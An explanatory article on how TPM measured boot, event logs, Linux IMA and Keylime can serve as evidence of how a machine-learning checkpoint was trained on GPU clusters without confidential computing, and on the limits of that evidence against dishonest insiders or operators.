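# TPM measured boot as training provenance evidence where accelerators lack confidential computing

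## What does a training record claim, and where does a TPM come in?

A training record is a set of statements, with evidence, about how a developer produced a given checkpoint of a machine-learning model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, often with the optimizer's state, at one point in training. Customers, auditors and regulators can learn little about the data and code behind a model from its weights alone, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) observes that regulation and voluntary commitments still rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves. Training jobs leave logs, but *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) notes that common experiment trackers typically provide only unauthenticated metadata, so a reader cannot tell an original entry from an edited one.

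Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores measurements of software and signs them with keys it does not release. Some recent GPUs can also produce signed evidence about themselves, in a mode that vendors call confidential computing. But many clusters use chips that lack this mode, or the operator has left it off. The question for those clusters is how much of a training record a TPM can support.

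### One statement, eight claims

Suppose a developer publishes a statement that checkpoint X came from run R, with configuration C and dataset D, on a cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The cluster has 64 servers with eight GPUs each. C is a file that specifies the learning rate, batch size, random seed, starting weights and training code version. D is a list of several thousand data files.

This looks like a single claim, but it contains eight, and most of them can be false while the others are true.

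| Claim | What it asserts in the example | A way for it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Machine identity | The evidence comes from the 64 servers that the developer names. | A different computer answers under the name of server 17. |
| Boot state | Each server started the firmware, bootloader and kernel in the record. | Server 17 started a modified kernel. |
| Host code | The programs that ran on the servers' CPUs after start-up were the ones in the record. | Someone replaced the data loader an hour after start-up. |
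| Declared inputs | The job read configuration C and dataset D, and nothing else. | The job also read the test questions of a public benchmark. |
| Accelerator identity | The GPUs that did the work were the 512 A100s in the record. | Half of the work went to undeclared GPUs in another building. |
| Computation performed | The GPUs carried out the training that C and D prescribe. | The run stopped after 60% of the steps. |
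| Checkpoint origin | Run R produced the file X. | X is the output of another run, and someone copied it into R's folder. |
| Completeness of the record | The record leaves out nothing that shaped X. | The starting weights came from a month of earlier training that has no record. |

Some of these failures can happen without a hacker. Spoczynski and colleagues mention that a company that trains models for others can shorten or skip steps to save money, which makes the claim about computation false even if every machine and file is as described. They also want a verifier to be able to detect omitted or out-of-order stages. This is part of completeness, which is probably the hardest of the eight claims because it concerns things that did not happen. Every line in a signed log of run R can be correct even if the log has no entry for the month before the run.

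### Who might want a false record

Whether evidence is good enough depends on who would try to defeat it. An outside intruder gets in over the network, through a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, and wants something that nobody at the developer would approve, such as poisoned data in D. An insider with administrator rights can change any software on the 64 servers but does not control the building, hardware purchases or colleagues' accounts. An operator who owns the machines and wants a false record accepted also controls all of these things. In the running example, the operator is the developer, which might want to hide copyrighted data, say, or a run larger than it reported to a regulator.

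Suppose server 17 supplies a signed report of the firmware and kernel it started. If an intruder altered the bootloader to survive a reinstallation, the report will no longer match the expected values. But an insider can replace the data loader after the server has started cleanly, and the boot report will still be correct but won't include the change. The operator can do the same or, more easily, let all 64 servers start cleanly and train X somewhere else.

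A signed list of the files in D is similarly limited. Comparing the files with the list exposes an intruder who swapped one in storage, but an insider who can reach the signing key can sign a new list. The operator can also record D as the training data and train on something else, without tampering with anything.

Spoczynski and colleagues count as threats outsiders, malicious insiders at the companies that provide the computing, and model producers who misstate what went into a model to get round regulation. But they assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and they put physical attacks on it out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a software framework, but it excludes the attacks that the owner of the machines is best placed to carry out. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard document on attestation roles.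 It notes that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises and distrust one that belongs to someone else. An auditor of run R has this reason to distrust all 64 servers, because they all belong to someone else.

### Digests, signatures and the parties to attestation

A digest is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, and it identifies a file or value. The commonly used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same output. So 32 bytes are enough to identify configuration C, and another 32 can identify D if the developer hashes each data file and then hashes the list of results. A digest doesn't show whether the file is any good, so the checker also needs a reference value, which is a digest or property it has decided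 to accept.

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message has not changed since it was signed. A valid signature on a statement of C's digest shows that the holder of the private key signed the statement, but not that the training job ever opened C.

Attestation combines the two. A machine produces signed evidence about its own state, and someone elsewhere appraises it. RFC 9334, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz and colleagues, defines the terms. The *attester* produces the evidence. The *verifier* compares it with reference values, under a policy, and issues a result. The *relying party* acts on that result. In the running example, the attesters are the 64 servers, the verifier is software that an auditor might run, and the relying party is the customer or regulator who must decide whether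 to believe the statement about X.

Birkholz and colleagues define two further roles. An endorser, usually a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence, for instance with a certificate for a signing key inside the hardware. A reference value provider supplies the values that count as acceptable. The server's maker or a Linux distributor can do this for firmware and kernels, but normally only the developer, the party under examination, can do it for the training code and for C. An auditor can still use the developer's values but has to read the code behind them first, because without that check a match shows only that the developer ran what it said it would run.

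The architecture lets one organization hold several roles, including attester and verifier. This is fine when a company checks its own fleet for intruders, but when the company itself is under suspicion, a result from its own verifier is no more trustworthy than the company's own claim. There are two common arrangements. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and then shows the result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier it trusts. A developer with many customers would presumably prefer the passport model, and its customers would then want to know who ran the verifier.

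Firmware can measure the bootloader, and the bootloader can measure the kernel it starts, but no earlier component measures the first one. Birkholz and colleagues call components *roots of trust* when an endorser has to vouch for them because no evidence about them exists. Ruiloba Portilla writes that a hardware root is harder to tamper with than a firmware root but hard to patch, and that a firmware root is easier to compromise because it is easier to update.

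### What a TPM is

A TPM holds signing keys and a small set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software sends digests to the TPM, which hashes each one into a register. On request, the TPM produces a quote, a signed statement of the register values that includes a fresh number from the verifier.

According to Birkholz and colleagues, a TPM does not actively collect claims, so some other component has to feed it values. The evidence is therefore no more reliable than the weaker of the TPM and that component. If the training job on server 17 sends the digest of C, the TPM will record that digest and sign for it, whether or not the job then trains with C. GPU work does not pass through the TPM. The TPM is best suited to the claims at the start of the table above, machine identity and boot state. Claims further down depend on software that somebody has to trust for other reasons.

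TPMs come in several forms, which differ in who can interfere with them.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, with a certificate from its maker. Its keys are hard to extract, but it connects to the CPU over a bus. The server's owner, unlike an intruder on the network, has physical access to the board and can tap that bus, or reset the chip and send it a clean set of digests.

A firmware TPM is code that runs in a protected part of the processor or chipset. It has no exposed bus, but its security depends on that processor's firmware.

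A virtual TPM is software that a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server, provides to each of its guests. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read or rewrite the virtual TPM's state, so this is the weakest form of TPM if the developer runs the hypervisor. If the developer instead rents its A100s as virtual machines from a cloud company, the developer does not control the hypervisor and cannot open the chassis. The virtual TPM may then be better protected from a dishonest developer than a discrete chip in the developer's own building would be, but the relying party also has to trust the cloud company.

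### Which accelerators have a confidential mode

A confidential GPU runs in a mode that isolates its work from the host's administrators. It signs a report on its firmware and mode with a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. This report adds hardware evidence from the chip that does the training, whereas a TPM's evidence covers only the host.

The A100 has no confidential computing mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, all newer generations than the A100's. elsiejang1's 2026 blog survey, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, dates the feature's first shipment to July 2023, with the Hopper-based H100, and finds no on-chip equivalent from the other large chipmakers. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* gives details for individual models.

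| Accelerator | Confidential mode | According to |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | None | elsiejang1 |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 | Yes, for a single GPU, or for several through a variant called Protected PCIe | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA B200 | Yes, for one or several GPUs | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, across a rack of 72 GPUs | NVIDIA |
| AMD Instinct | None on the chip, though a protected virtual machine on the CPU can extend its boundary to the GPU | elsiejang1 |
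| Google TPU | None on the chip, though TPUv7 has a root of trust and secure boot | elsiejang1 |
| AWS Trainium, Inferentia | None on the chip, though AWS isolates and attests the platform around it | elsiejang1 |

The rows for AMD, Google and AWS are less certain than the rest. For TPUs, elsiejang1 relies on what a Google representative said at a workshop in October 2025. For the other chips, the evidence is that public documents don't mention the feature, which is weaker, and any of these makers may have added something since. Chips with a recent architecture can also lack support. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the GB10, a small Blackwell chip, does not support confidential computing. NVIDIA warns in *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* that support "changes quickly" and depends on the exact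 combination of parts.

### Why operators leave it off

NVIDIA's documents list the restrictions that come with confidential computing mode, but not how many customers switch it off or why. Every GPU in the server has to be in the mode and assigned to the same protected virtual machine, so an operator cannot reserve half a server for confidential jobs. NVIDIA's configuration checklist, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, adds that the mode does not support MIG or vGPU, the two features for dividing a GPU among several users, so a company that rents out fractions of GPUs cannot offer confidential computing on them.

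The mode also depends on the rest of the machine. Intel (2026) stresses that a GPU is not a complete protected environment on its own and relies on a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU shields from the hypervisor, to establish trust in the GPU and handle the encrypted traffic. This requires both a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines and system software to match. For Protected PCIe on Intel hosts, NVIDIA specifies a version of Ubuntu "with patches". The mode also requires virtualization, which much of the industry is moving away from. In a post about its Rubin platform, NVIDIA describes a shift towards bare-metal machines for AI, where the customer's software runs directly on the hardware.

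Training has been a poor fit for another reason. According to elsiejang1, Hopper GPUs do not support confidential computing for large-scale training. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes for the B200 list only one GPU per virtual machine. A later NVIDIA post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, describes up to eight together, with encrypted links between them. The post reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed, with the losses coming from encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU and from the extra time needed to launch each piece of work. These measurements don't show how much speed a training run across 64 servers would lose, which matters to an operator who pays for GPUs by the hour.

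NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three mutually distrustful parties that the mode is meant to protect: the owners of the model, the infrastructure and the data. It does not include an outside auditor who distrusts the developer. NVIDIA now offers a bare-metal version that removes the need for a virtual machine, but according to its documentation, the tenant's own host software and administrators must still be trusted. This suits a lab that distrusts the owner of the servers it rents, but a lab that trains on its own servers has much less reason to turn the mode on. If the lab itself is under suspicion, the bare-metal version requires trusting the lab's own administrators.

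## How does a machine prove what it booted?

Measured boot records each piece of a server's start-up software in the TPM's registers before that software runs, and the software cannot later remove the record. The TPM then signs the register values so that a remote verifier can check them. The verifier cannot rely on the operating system to report what booted, because a modified kernel can return any answer.

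### From the first instruction to the kernel

When server 17 powers on or resets, its CPU first runs a small piece of firmware on the motherboard. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standards, calls this code the root of trust for measurement. Its *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) permits changes to this code only through methods the manufacturer controls.

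From there, every component must measure the next one, by hashing it and sending the digest to the TPM, before handing over control. On a typical Linux server this happens in three steps.

1. The first code measures the rest of the UEFI firmware, UEFI being the standard that replaced the BIOS.
2. The UEFI firmware measures its own settings, any drivers that adapter cards supply, and the bootloader.
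3. The bootloader measures the kernel and the initrd, a small set of files that the kernel needs while it starts.

The bootloader can consist of several programs. NVIDIA's manual for InfiniBand switches describes a chain in which the firmware measures a small loader called Shim, Shim measures the GRUB bootloader, and GRUB measures the kernel.

Measured boot records what code runs but doesn't stop bad code from running. If an intruder has altered the bootloader on server 17, the firmware records the altered bootloader's digest and then runs that bootloader. The altered bootloader can then send the TPM the approved kernel's digest and load a different kernel. The record would list the approved kernel, but the verifier would find that the bootloader's digest matches nothing on its list, and it couldn't rely on any later entry. Confidence in each component depends on the one that measured it,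 which the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) calls transitive trust.

The firmware profile reserves PCRs 0 to 7 for the firmware and PCRs 8 to 15 for the operating system. All of them can return to their starting values only when the whole machine resets. Before the firmware hands over control, it adds a separator, a fixed value that marks the end of its own entries, to each of PCRs 0 to 7. Later software can still add entries to these registers, but it cannot make them look like the firmware's.

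The profile also allows manufacturers to let the owner turn measurement off. With measurement off, the firmware hides the TPM from the operating system, closes the first eight registers and logs nothing. An auditor of run R should treat missing boot evidence from server 17 as a failed check, since the owner can turn off measurement from a setup menu.

### How a register accumulates digests

A TPM has few registers and a server measures dozens of components, so each register has to hold many digests. The TPM does this with one operation, which the library specification calls *extend*:

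PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. With SHA-256, the old value and the new digest are 32 bytes each, and the TPM replaces the old value with the 32-byte hash of the joined pair. A register normally starts as all zeros, so after event A and then event B it holds H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B).

In this example, every value has two digits, and a toy hash function H joins two values into a four-digit number and returns the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the bootloader's digest A is 12 and the kernel's digest B is 45.

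| Order of events | Register after the first | Register after the second |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0012 gives 12 | 1245 gives 81 |
| B, then A | 0045 gives 45 | 4512 gives 50 |

The same two events produce a value of 81 in one order and 50 in the other. This exposes a change in the boot sequence, but two harmless drivers loading in a different order will also produce an unfamiliar value.

The toy function is useless for security. Suppose an intruder's bootloader has the digest 30, which leaves 30 in the register, and the intruder wants the register to end at 81, as it would after a clean start. The bootloader can send 88 in place of the kernel's digest, because 3088 also leaves a remainder of 81. There are only 97 possible values, so anyone can find 88 by trial. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a digest that would bring the register back to the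 expected value. Software can therefore add any digest to a PCR, but it can't undo the effect of earlier ones.

### Secure Boot and GPU drivers

Secure Boot is a separate feature from measured boot. The firmware holds a list of accepted keys and blocks any bootloader or driver that none of those keys has signed. Measured boot records everything it covers without blocking any of it. A server can have either feature on without the other. If server 17 has only Secure Boot, it may well be better protected against intruders, but the auditor has no signed evidence of what it started.

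The firmware records in PCR 7 whether Secure Boot was on and which keys it accepted, so the verifier can judge code by who signed it as well as by its digest. According to the library specification, a verifier that judges by digest must know every acceptable version, while one that judges by signer must accept whatever the signer has released, including versions with known flaws. The specification suggests recording both, so that a verifier can accept a vendor's code in general and still reject one bad release.

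Secure Boot causes extra work on training servers. A GPU driver on Linux is a kernel module, which is code that loads into the running kernel, and it usually does not come with the Linux distribution. According to Strzelczyk and Eidelman (2025), in *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads*, a system with Secure Boot on will refuse a GPU driver that someone installed by hand, because it lacks an accepted signature. Their procedure for Google Cloud has five steps:

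1. Generate a certificate for signing the driver.
2. Start a fresh virtual machine with Secure Boot off.
3. Install the GPU driver and sign it.
4. Make a disk image from that machine and add the certificate to the image's list of trusted ones.
5. Start new machines from the image with Secure Boot on.

A script does all of this in up to half an hour. But Secure Boot is off by default on Google's virtual machines, so a customer who skips the procedure gets a working GPU without signature enforcement. Sometimes the vendor has already signed the module. For an appliance that manages InfiniBand networks, NVIDIA supplies its own kernel-signing certificate, which the administrator must add to the Machine Owner Key database before turning Secure Boot on.

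If the developer signs its own drivers, an intruder without the signing key cannot load a modified one. But an insider might have access to the key, and the operator certainly does, so the operator can sign a modified driver as easily as the original. The auditor can tell from the key list in PCR 7 that server 17 accepted the developer's certificate, but not which modules the developer signed. The boot record may not include the driver at all, because Linux often loads it from disk after the bootloader has finished. In that case, the kernel's own file measurement, IMA, has to record it.

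### Two keys in one TPM

The auditor also has to know that the key used to sign the register values belongs to a real TPM. Every TPM can derive an *endorsement key* from an effectively unique secret seed, and the TPM's manufacturer normally issues a certificate for this key. According to the library specification, an endorsement key without a certificate is no more trustworthy than one generated by ordinary software.

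Most endorsement keys can decrypt messages but not sign them, so the TPM generates a second key, the *attestation key*. To prevent forgery, this key signs only digests that the TPM has computed itself. Every statement the TPM generates about its own state starts with four fixed bytes, FF 54 43 47 in hexadecimal, the last three of which spell "TCG". If software on server 17 creates a false statement that starts with the same four bytes and sends it to the TPM for hashing, the TPM detects those bytes and does not issue the ticket needed to sign the digest with the attestation key.

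The auditor still needs proof that the attestation key and the certified endorsement key are in the same TPM. Google's *Credential Activation* explains the usual method, which is a challenge.

1. Server 17 sends the verifier both public keys, with the properties of the attestation key.
2. The verifier checks the endorsement key's certificate and picks a random secret. It encrypts the secret so that only the endorsement key can recover it, and ties the result to the exact attestation key that server 17 described.
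3. Server 17 passes the encrypted challenge to its TPM, which releases the secret only if it holds both keys and the properties match.
4. Server 17 returns the secret.

A correct answer also confirms the attestation key's properties, for example that nobody can export it from the TPM. After that, the verifier can accept the key's signatures without repeating the challenge. Relying parties who don't want to run the challenge themselves can use Intel's attestation service, which issues a certificate for the attestation key that a verifier can check like any other certificate.

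The challenge proves that both keys are in one genuine TPM, but not that the TPM is in server 17. The library specification relies on a *platform certificate* to show that. In it, the server's manufacturer or another authority vouches that a particular TPM belongs to a particular machine. This gap matters little to a company defending its own fleet against intruders, but an operator who wants a false record could have a clean machine answer as server 17. The auditor would need the platform certificate or a site visit to notice.

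Training records may also be needed for longer than their signatures remain secure. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced a version of the TPM standard that adds quantum-resistant algorithms for both kinds of key. The TPMs in a cluster of A100 servers predate this version, so their stored signatures would lose value as evidence if someone built a quantum computer able to forge them.

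### The quote and the event log

Once the keys are in place, the verifier sends a fresh number and requests a quote of the registers it needs to check. The quote must contain that number, so an insider can't replay one from before a kernel was replaced. *Device Identity Attestation with tpm2-tools*, a mailing-list post, gives a command sequence that combines this step with the challenge. The secret that the TPM recovers serves as the fresh number in a quote of PCRs 0 to 9, so one exchange covers both identity and boot state.

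PCRs 0 to 7 keep the record of a start-up until the next reset. If server 17 has not restarted since run R began, a quote it produces in the third week still describes the start-up at the beginning of the run. By the time an auditor arrives six months later, the server has probably restarted many times, so only quotes stored during the run are useful. Someone other than the developer must have supplied the fresh numbers for those quotes at the time, or the auditor can't use the numbers to tell when the TPM signed the quotes.

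The quoted values are hashes of hashes, so they don't reveal which components went into them. The firmware therefore keeps an event log, which lists each measurement with its register, digest and description. The log is stored in ordinary memory without protection, so the verifier checks it by replaying it, starting from zero and extending each digest in turn. In the toy example, replaying a log with the entries 12 and 45 produces 81. If the quoted value is also 81, the digests in the log are the ones the TPM received, in the same order. If an insider deletes the 45 or changes it to 46, the replay produces a different value and the verifier rejects the log.

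The replay does not protect everything in the log. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, warns that the hash does not cover event types and descriptions. Someone who controls server 17 can relabel an entry as a routine vendor driver without changing its digest, and the replay will still succeed. The verifier should therefore look up the digest and treat the label only as a hint. Some entries, such as Secure Boot settings, contain the data that the firmware hashed, so the verifier can hash it again and compare the digests.

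### A worked case: NVIDIA's Infra Controller

NVIDIA's Infra Controller (NICo) manages bare-metal servers in AI clusters that several tenants share. One of its design principles is "The machine is untrustworthy." NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* describes how NICo checks the servers.

When a server joins the cluster, it boots a small discovery image containing a program called scout. Scout sends the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key to a central service, which checks it against manufacturers' certificates that an administrator has installed. NVIDIA kept the installation step manual so that a person confirms where those certificates came from. The service then sends a challenge for the TPM to solve and compares the reported PCR values with a stored set. If the check fails, scout retries once a minute for ten years. If it succeeds, scout receives the credentials it needs for all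 further communication with the controller.

The documentation goes through the event log of a sample Dell machine.

| PCR | Contents on the Dell machine |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first firmware code and its version, and other parts of the platform firmware |
| 1 | Firmware settings, boot order and boot entries |
| 2 | 29 UEFI driver images |
| 3 | A separator only |
| 4 | A Dell system program and the boot application scout.efi |
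| 5 | The handover from firmware to operating system |
| 6 | A separator only |
| 7 | The Secure Boot setting and key lists, and the state of DMA protection |
| 8 | The name "scout.efi" |
| 9 | Load options and initrd tags |
| 10 | A marker, recorded as the letter "s" |
| 11 | Kernel, initrd, command line and version data, all from one combined boot file |

The most informative entries are in PCR 7. They show that Secure Boot was off on this machine, and so was DMA protection, which limits the memory that attached devices can reach. A quote of these registers would pass every cryptographic check and be reliable evidence of a weakly protected start-up. The verifier needs a policy on such settings because the TPM signs quotes whether or not the configuration is secure.

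The registers also vary in how much they reveal. The log identifies the 29 drivers in PCR 2 mostly by length, memory address and device path, so a verifier can tell that one has changed but can't easily identify it. If an intruder replaced scout.efi with another file of the same name, PCRs 4 and 11 would change because they depend on the file's contents, but PCR 8 would stay the same because it records only a file name.

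NICo gets its stored values by *trust on first use*. It assumes that a server is clean when it arrives and saves the first measurements as "golden values", grouped into bundles by manufacturer, product name and BIOS version. If an intruder later alters a server's firmware, the change will cause a mismatch, provided that the bundle includes the affected register, but the golden values will already reflect any changes made before delivery. The method offers little protection against a dishonest operator, because the operator chooses what the servers boot on the first day and a later match shows only that they still boot the same thing.

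Administrators can weaken the check further. They can approve one report from one machine, or set a persistent rule that approves every report from every machine on the site. NVIDIA's example of the persistent rule builds bundles from PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6, and NVIDIA warns in the documentation that such a rule enforces no particular values. On the sample Dell machine, two of those four registers held only a separator, and none held a measurement of the kernel. So if a training record includes a NICo status of "Measured" for all 64 servers, an auditor would want to see the approval rules and the list of registers before giving that status any weight.

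The check also doesn't cover the boot that matters most for training. NICo normally runs it when a server joins the cluster and again after a tenant returns the server. Both times the server has booted the discovery image, whereas the tenant's own operating system runs in between. If the developer rented server 17 for run R, NICo could confirm that the discovery image was unchanged before and after the run, but the auditor would need a separate quote from the developer's system to learn which kernel ran during training.

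NVIDIA also states that measured boot is not suitable for monitoring firmware outside UEFI, which on a GPU server includes the firmware on GPUs, disks and network cards. According to NICo's documentation, DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors, do not support measured boot because they have no TPM. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. Under the Trusted Computing Group's profile, the main firmware must try to detect such a controller and record its type and version. The profile recommends measuring the controller's code if only the main firmware can update it, and assigns the measurement to PCR 2 if anything else can. NVIDIA's description of the Dell log mentions no such entry, so a changed controller on that machine might not alter any of the twelve registers.

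### Why reference values are hard to obtain

Trust on first use lets NICo work without reference values from anyone else. According to Unmitigated Risk, no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed, and the main obstacle is the number of firmware and software combinations. A fleet with 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 initrds has 72 valid combinations for one hardware model. With five hardware models there are 360, and boot parameters add more.

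The combinations multiply because the verifier compares final register values as a set. If it instead compares individual events from the event log, the same hardware model needs only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 reference digests, not counting settings and drivers. This removes much of the difficulty, but the verifier still needs a source for those 12 digests.

Those can be hard to get for other reasons. Some firmware entries in the log give only a memory address and a length, so a verifier cannot tell from them what the firmware measured. The 2023 firmware profile adds a description field to fix this, but servers with older firmware still produce the old entries. Unmitigated Risk also reports that Intel discloses some of its measurement methods only under a confidentiality agreement, and that Dell puts configuration data into PCR 6 in undocumented formats. The Dell machine in NVIDIA's example had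 only a separator in PCR 6, so its contents presumably vary by model.

The order of events can also change between two starts of the same machine. The firmware profile requires firmware to keep its order consistent, but the operating system's start-up code is less predictable. The Trusted Computing Group says, in a passage the blog post quotes, that "there may never be a single 'known good' PCR value" for that code.

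Standard formats for publishing reference values already exist, and the post's main complaint is that most manufacturers don't use them. NVIDIA is one exception. Its *TPM Reference Measurements* says the company publishes values for each software and firmware release of the systems it covers, but only for registers that stay the same across machines. For the host computer in its switch trays, NVIDIA currently supports attestation of PCRs 0 and 7 only, which leaves out PCR 4, where its InfiniBand switches record the bootloader and kernel. Dasharo, an open-firmware project, documents what its firmware measures so that others can reconstruct the registers, though bootloaders add events that the project doesn't control. These efforts show that publication is feasible, but they don't help with server 17 unless its manufacturer does the same.

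### Exact values, log policies and signed baselines

A verifier can use reference values in several ways, and a routine kernel update on server 17 brings out the differences.

With *exact matching*, the verifier keeps a list of acceptable register values. After the update, it rejects the server until someone adds the new value. Unmitigated Risk considers this practical mainly for small sealed environments where an image always produces the same measurement. It quotes a statement from Keylime, an open-source attestation system, that direct matching is "only useful when the boot chain does not change often".

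With a *log policy*, the verifier replays the event log and applies rules to its entries, such as "the firmware version is on the approved list" or "a trusted key signed the kernel". A kernel update changes one entry, and the server passes without further work if the new kernel has an accepted signature. The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft Azure all check log properties this way. However, the verifier has to parse and interpret each manufacturer's log format.

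With a *signed baseline*, the verifier accepts any register values that a particular key has signed. After the update, the security team records the new values and signs them.

| Method | What a kernel update requires | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | A new register value on the list | Whoever supplied the list |
| Log policy | Often nothing, if a trusted key signed the kernel | The rules, and the vendors whose digests and signatures they accept |
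| Signed baseline | A new signature on the new values | Whoever holds the signing key |

Unmitigated Risk ranks exact matching as the strongest of the three methods and signed baselines as the weakest, and it ranks checking only the endorsement key below all three. That order makes sense for a company that verifies its own machines. For an auditor of run R, the source of the values probably matters more than the method. An exact match with values that the developer captured on its own servers shows consistency, whereas a looser policy based on the Linux distributor's signatures relies on a party with no stake in the result. A signed baseline is very weak evidence if the developer holds the signing key, because the developer is then approving its own servers.

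A training cluster is easier to check than an office fleet because its servers are often identical and the developer can agree to freeze their software for the length of a run. If all 64 servers have the same firmware, bootloader, kernel and initrd, the 72 combinations shrink to one. The auditor could then inspect the kernel's source code, build it independently and calculate the expected digest, as long as the build gives the same output every time. PCR 1 would still differ between servers with different boot entries, and a run of several months might need an urgent security update. But that leaves only a handful of documented changes, which an auditor can manage.

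### What a virtual TPM asks the verifier to trust

A quote from a virtual TPM looks much like one from a physical TPM, and the verifier replays the log in the same way. But, as Unmitigated Risk points out, the quote is no more trustworthy than the software and hardware that host the virtual TPM.

In a virtual machine, the registers record the virtual machine's own start-up, from its virtual firmware to its kernel, but normally not the firmware of the physical server underneath. On Google Cloud, according to Strzelczyk and Eidelman, the virtual TPM is the root of trust for a virtual machine, and Google's virtualization layer protects it with the help of the company's Titan security chips. Anyone verifying a training job there therefore has to trust Google's hypervisor and the Google staff who can change it.

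A cloud provider can also place the virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine. The verifier then needs the CPU's attestation evidence as well as the quote, and trusts the CPU maker's isolation instead of the hypervisor. This protection has failed before. The blog post cites an insecure hash that Google found in AMD's check of microcode signatures, and the March 2026 extraction of a master key from an Intel processor.

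If the developer runs the hypervisor on its own 64 servers, the auditor would first need a quote from each server's physical TPM to establish which hypervisor started. The auditor would then have to examine that hypervisor's code to find out whether it lets an administrator rewrite the virtual TPM's registers.

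## What can Linux IMA and Keylime show about the code running after boot?

A quote of the boot registers describes server 17 up to the start of its kernel. Run R then lasts for weeks, while the server loads drivers, starts containers and runs the training program. During the run, the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs open or execute them, adds each digest to a log and extends it into the TPM. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, collects these logs from many servers and compares them with a list of approved files.

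Linux IMA and Keylime together provide most of the TPM evidence for the claim about what code ran on the host. The scope of that evidence depends on which files IMA measures, and the published example policies leave out a large part of a typical training job.

### An IMA rule and a log entry

IMA follows a policy, which is a list of rules. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, each rule consists of an action and some conditions, as in this example:

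`measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=0`

The IMA rule `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=0` measures a file when three conditions are met. `func=FILE_CHECK` applies the rule when a program opens a file, `mask=MAY_READ` limits it to files opened for reading, and `uid=0` limits it to programs running as root, the administrator account. Other values of `func` apply a rule when the kernel executes a program, maps a shared library into memory, or loads a module or firmware file. A `dont_measure` rule exempts files from measurement. IMA uses the first rule that matches, so policies usually list exemptions first.

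Each measurement adds a line to the log. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* has a sample, here with the digests shortened:

`10 3d1452eb… ima-ng sha1:a212d835… /usr/lib/systemd/systemd`

The first field is the register, PCR 10. The second is a digest of the entry, the third, `ima-ng`, names the entry's format, and the last two are the file's digest and path. The kernel extends PCR 10 with the entry's digest, which covers both the file's digest and its path, so the replay fails if an insider changes the path in a log entry. The descriptions in the boot log have no such protection. The first line of every IMA log is called `boot_aggregate` and contains a digest of the boot registers, which ties the log to one start-up.

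The sample uses SHA-1, and since 2017 researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. An operator who writes both files could show the auditor one and run the other. This is of little use to an intruder, who would have to match the digest of a file that somebody else wrote. The auditor should insist on SHA-256, which Keylime's developers expect on more recent systems.

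IMA also logs only what its policy covers. An administrator can load a policy by writing it to a special file, and one extra exemption would keep a program out of server 17's log without leaving a visible gap. The developer could address this by putting the policy in the boot image, which measured boot covers, and using a kernel that accepts only one policy per start-up.

IMA can block files as well as record them. This feature, called appraisal, compares a file with a hash or signature that the file system stores alongside it. According to the IMA documentation, the kernel in "enforce" mode checks the hash when a program reads the file, and updates it when the last program writing to the file closes it. An insider who edits the data loader in the ordinary way would therefore leave it with a valid hash. A signature gives more protection, because the insider would need the signing key to make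 a new one.

### One Keylime cycle

Keylime has four components. The *agent* runs on each server, the *registrar* stores the servers' TPM keys, the *verifier* checks the evidence, and the *tenant* is the command-line tool administrators use to manage the other three. One cycle for server 17 works as follows.

1. The agent starts and sends the registrar the TPM's endorsement key, its certificate and an attestation key. The registrar confirms that both keys belong to one TPM. According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), Keylime accepts only TPMs with a certificate from a manufacturer on its list.
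2. An administrator uses the tenant to add server 17 to the verifier, together with a *runtime policy* that lists the approved files.
3. The verifier sends the agent a fresh number and a list of registers.
4. The agent obtains a quote from the TPM and returns it with the IMA log.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the fresh number, then replays the log. The result must equal the quoted value of PCR 10.
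6. The verifier compares each entry with the runtime policy. If everything matches, it repeats the process from step 3 after a short interval.
7. If an entry doesn't match, the verifier marks the server as failed and can send a revocation notice to other systems.

To test the last step, Keylime's developers suggest writing a script that prints "hello world" and running it as root. In their example, the verifier reports 781 good entries and one file that is not on the approved list, then marks the agent as failed and stops polling it.

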